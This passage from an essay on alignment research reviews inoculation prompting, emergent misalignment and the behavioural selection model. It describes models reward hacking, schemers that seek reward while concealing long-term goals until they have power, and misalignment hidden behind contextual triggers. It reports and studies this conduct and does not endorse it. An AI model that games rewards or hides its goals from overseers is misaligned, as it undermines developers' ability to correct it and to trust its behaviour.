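Tan and colleagues separate a useful trait from the one that comes with it by adding a sentence to the training data, a method they call inoculation prompting. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. But when they began each training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and removed it after training, the model answered in English and still often used capitals.

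They suggest the instruction works because it already makes the model answer in Spanish, so the Spanish in the examples produces little error. Most of the remaining error comes from the capitals, so training mainly changes how the model capitalizes. Unlike recombination, which separates two genes, the instruction leaves both traits together in every training example, but training builds the Spanish into the model less.

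The loss scored the Spanish too, so it was not a passenger in the ordinary training. Emergent misalignment is closer to a true passenger. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code, the examples of reward hacking and the unusual tastes. In all three cases the model still learned the narrow behaviour but became far less misaligned, so the narrow behaviour does not require broad misalignment. Presumably the instruction already activated the malicious persona, so training strengthened it less.

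The wording matters, since a similar instruction that didn't mention flaws in the code had no such effect. In another test, the researchers first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction. A matching instruction about Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

Inoculation can also weaken the trait that researchers want to keep. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish weakened the learning of capitals, but not in a smaller model. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues taught a model to be playful without also making it brief, and the model kept nearly all the playfulness. They also saw cases of over-inoculation.

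Jose and Stastny told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. It cheated, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from this method in their own models.

### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris have proposed a way to predict which motivations training will leave in a model. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, use "motivation" for any pattern in the network that favours actions it expects to bring about a certain result. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. They describe three kinds of motivation that could do this equally well:

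- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something closely connected with being selected.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as more paperclips, and seeks reward so that it will have influence later.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the user, that together earn the most reward.

If the reward is flawed, a model with the motivation its developers intended scores lower than one that cheats, because it gives up the points that cheating would earn. Training may still produce the intended motivation, since it rarely finds the highest-scoring behaviour.

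All three kinds behave alike in training, so which one appears depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. These include what the model learned in pretraining, how simple a motivation is and how many different motivations each kind includes. For example, a schemer might be more likely than a fitness-seeker because very many different long-term goals would each lead to scheming.

Mallen and Shlegeris say that training selects for seeking long-run paperclips, because a competent paperclip-seeker would earn high reward. Sober's test gives a more exact answer. The model would have earned the same reward if it had wanted stamps instead, so training selected for having some long-term goal that gave the model a reason to seek reward, and the preference for paperclips was a passenger.

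Readers raised several objections to the original post, including that counting possible goals proves nothing without evidence about which goals neural networks tend to learn, and that capable systems may reflect on their motivations and change them. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen agrees that reflection might be the main cause of an AI's motivations. He also expects AI systems to influence one another's motivations once they have better memory and communication, much as human culture influences people's.

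The order of events in training can also matter. If a model tries a certain cheat early on, gets caught and stops, it may never discover a subtler version that would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris say their behavioural selection model won't be very helpful if the results of training often depend on the order of events in this way.

The model also does little to explain passengers. A student's liking for cats gained influence even though the behaviour it causes played no part, since the student was only producing numbers. Mallen and Shlegeris could attribute this to implicit priors, but they admit the term is something of a catch-all for everything except selection by behaviour.

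### When training no longer constrains the model

A passenger disposition stays in the parameters after training, and the model acts on it when a suitable situation arises. It can do so competently, using abilities that training selected for other reasons. The coin agent, for example, still dodged enemies skilfully as it ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues argue that this makes a wrong goal potentially more dangerous than a loss of ability.

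Training may remove some dispositions that a model never uses. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a schemer that only ever has to seek reward might lose its other aims and become a plain reward-seeker. Weight decay could contribute, unless the unused aims share weights with something useful, as the persona features seem to.

Asking a model is a poor way to find out which of its behaviours are passengers. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model then expressed this view and defended it when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored higher on misalignment (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than cheating models that had not seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

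Behavioural tests are better evidence, but they can miss a disposition that depends on a cue they leave out. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models almost never gave misaligned answers under ordinary conditions, but gave them more often when a system prompt merely mentioned writing code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context.

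In most of these experiments, researchers suspected a disposition and designed tests to bring it out. The results show that a passenger can affect what a model does in a new situation, but they don't measure how many other passengers a widely used model has. In a schemer, the passenger would be the goal. Its behaviour in training would reveal little about that goal, because a schemer that wanted paperclips and one that wanted stamps would act alike until they had enough power to pursue what they wanted.
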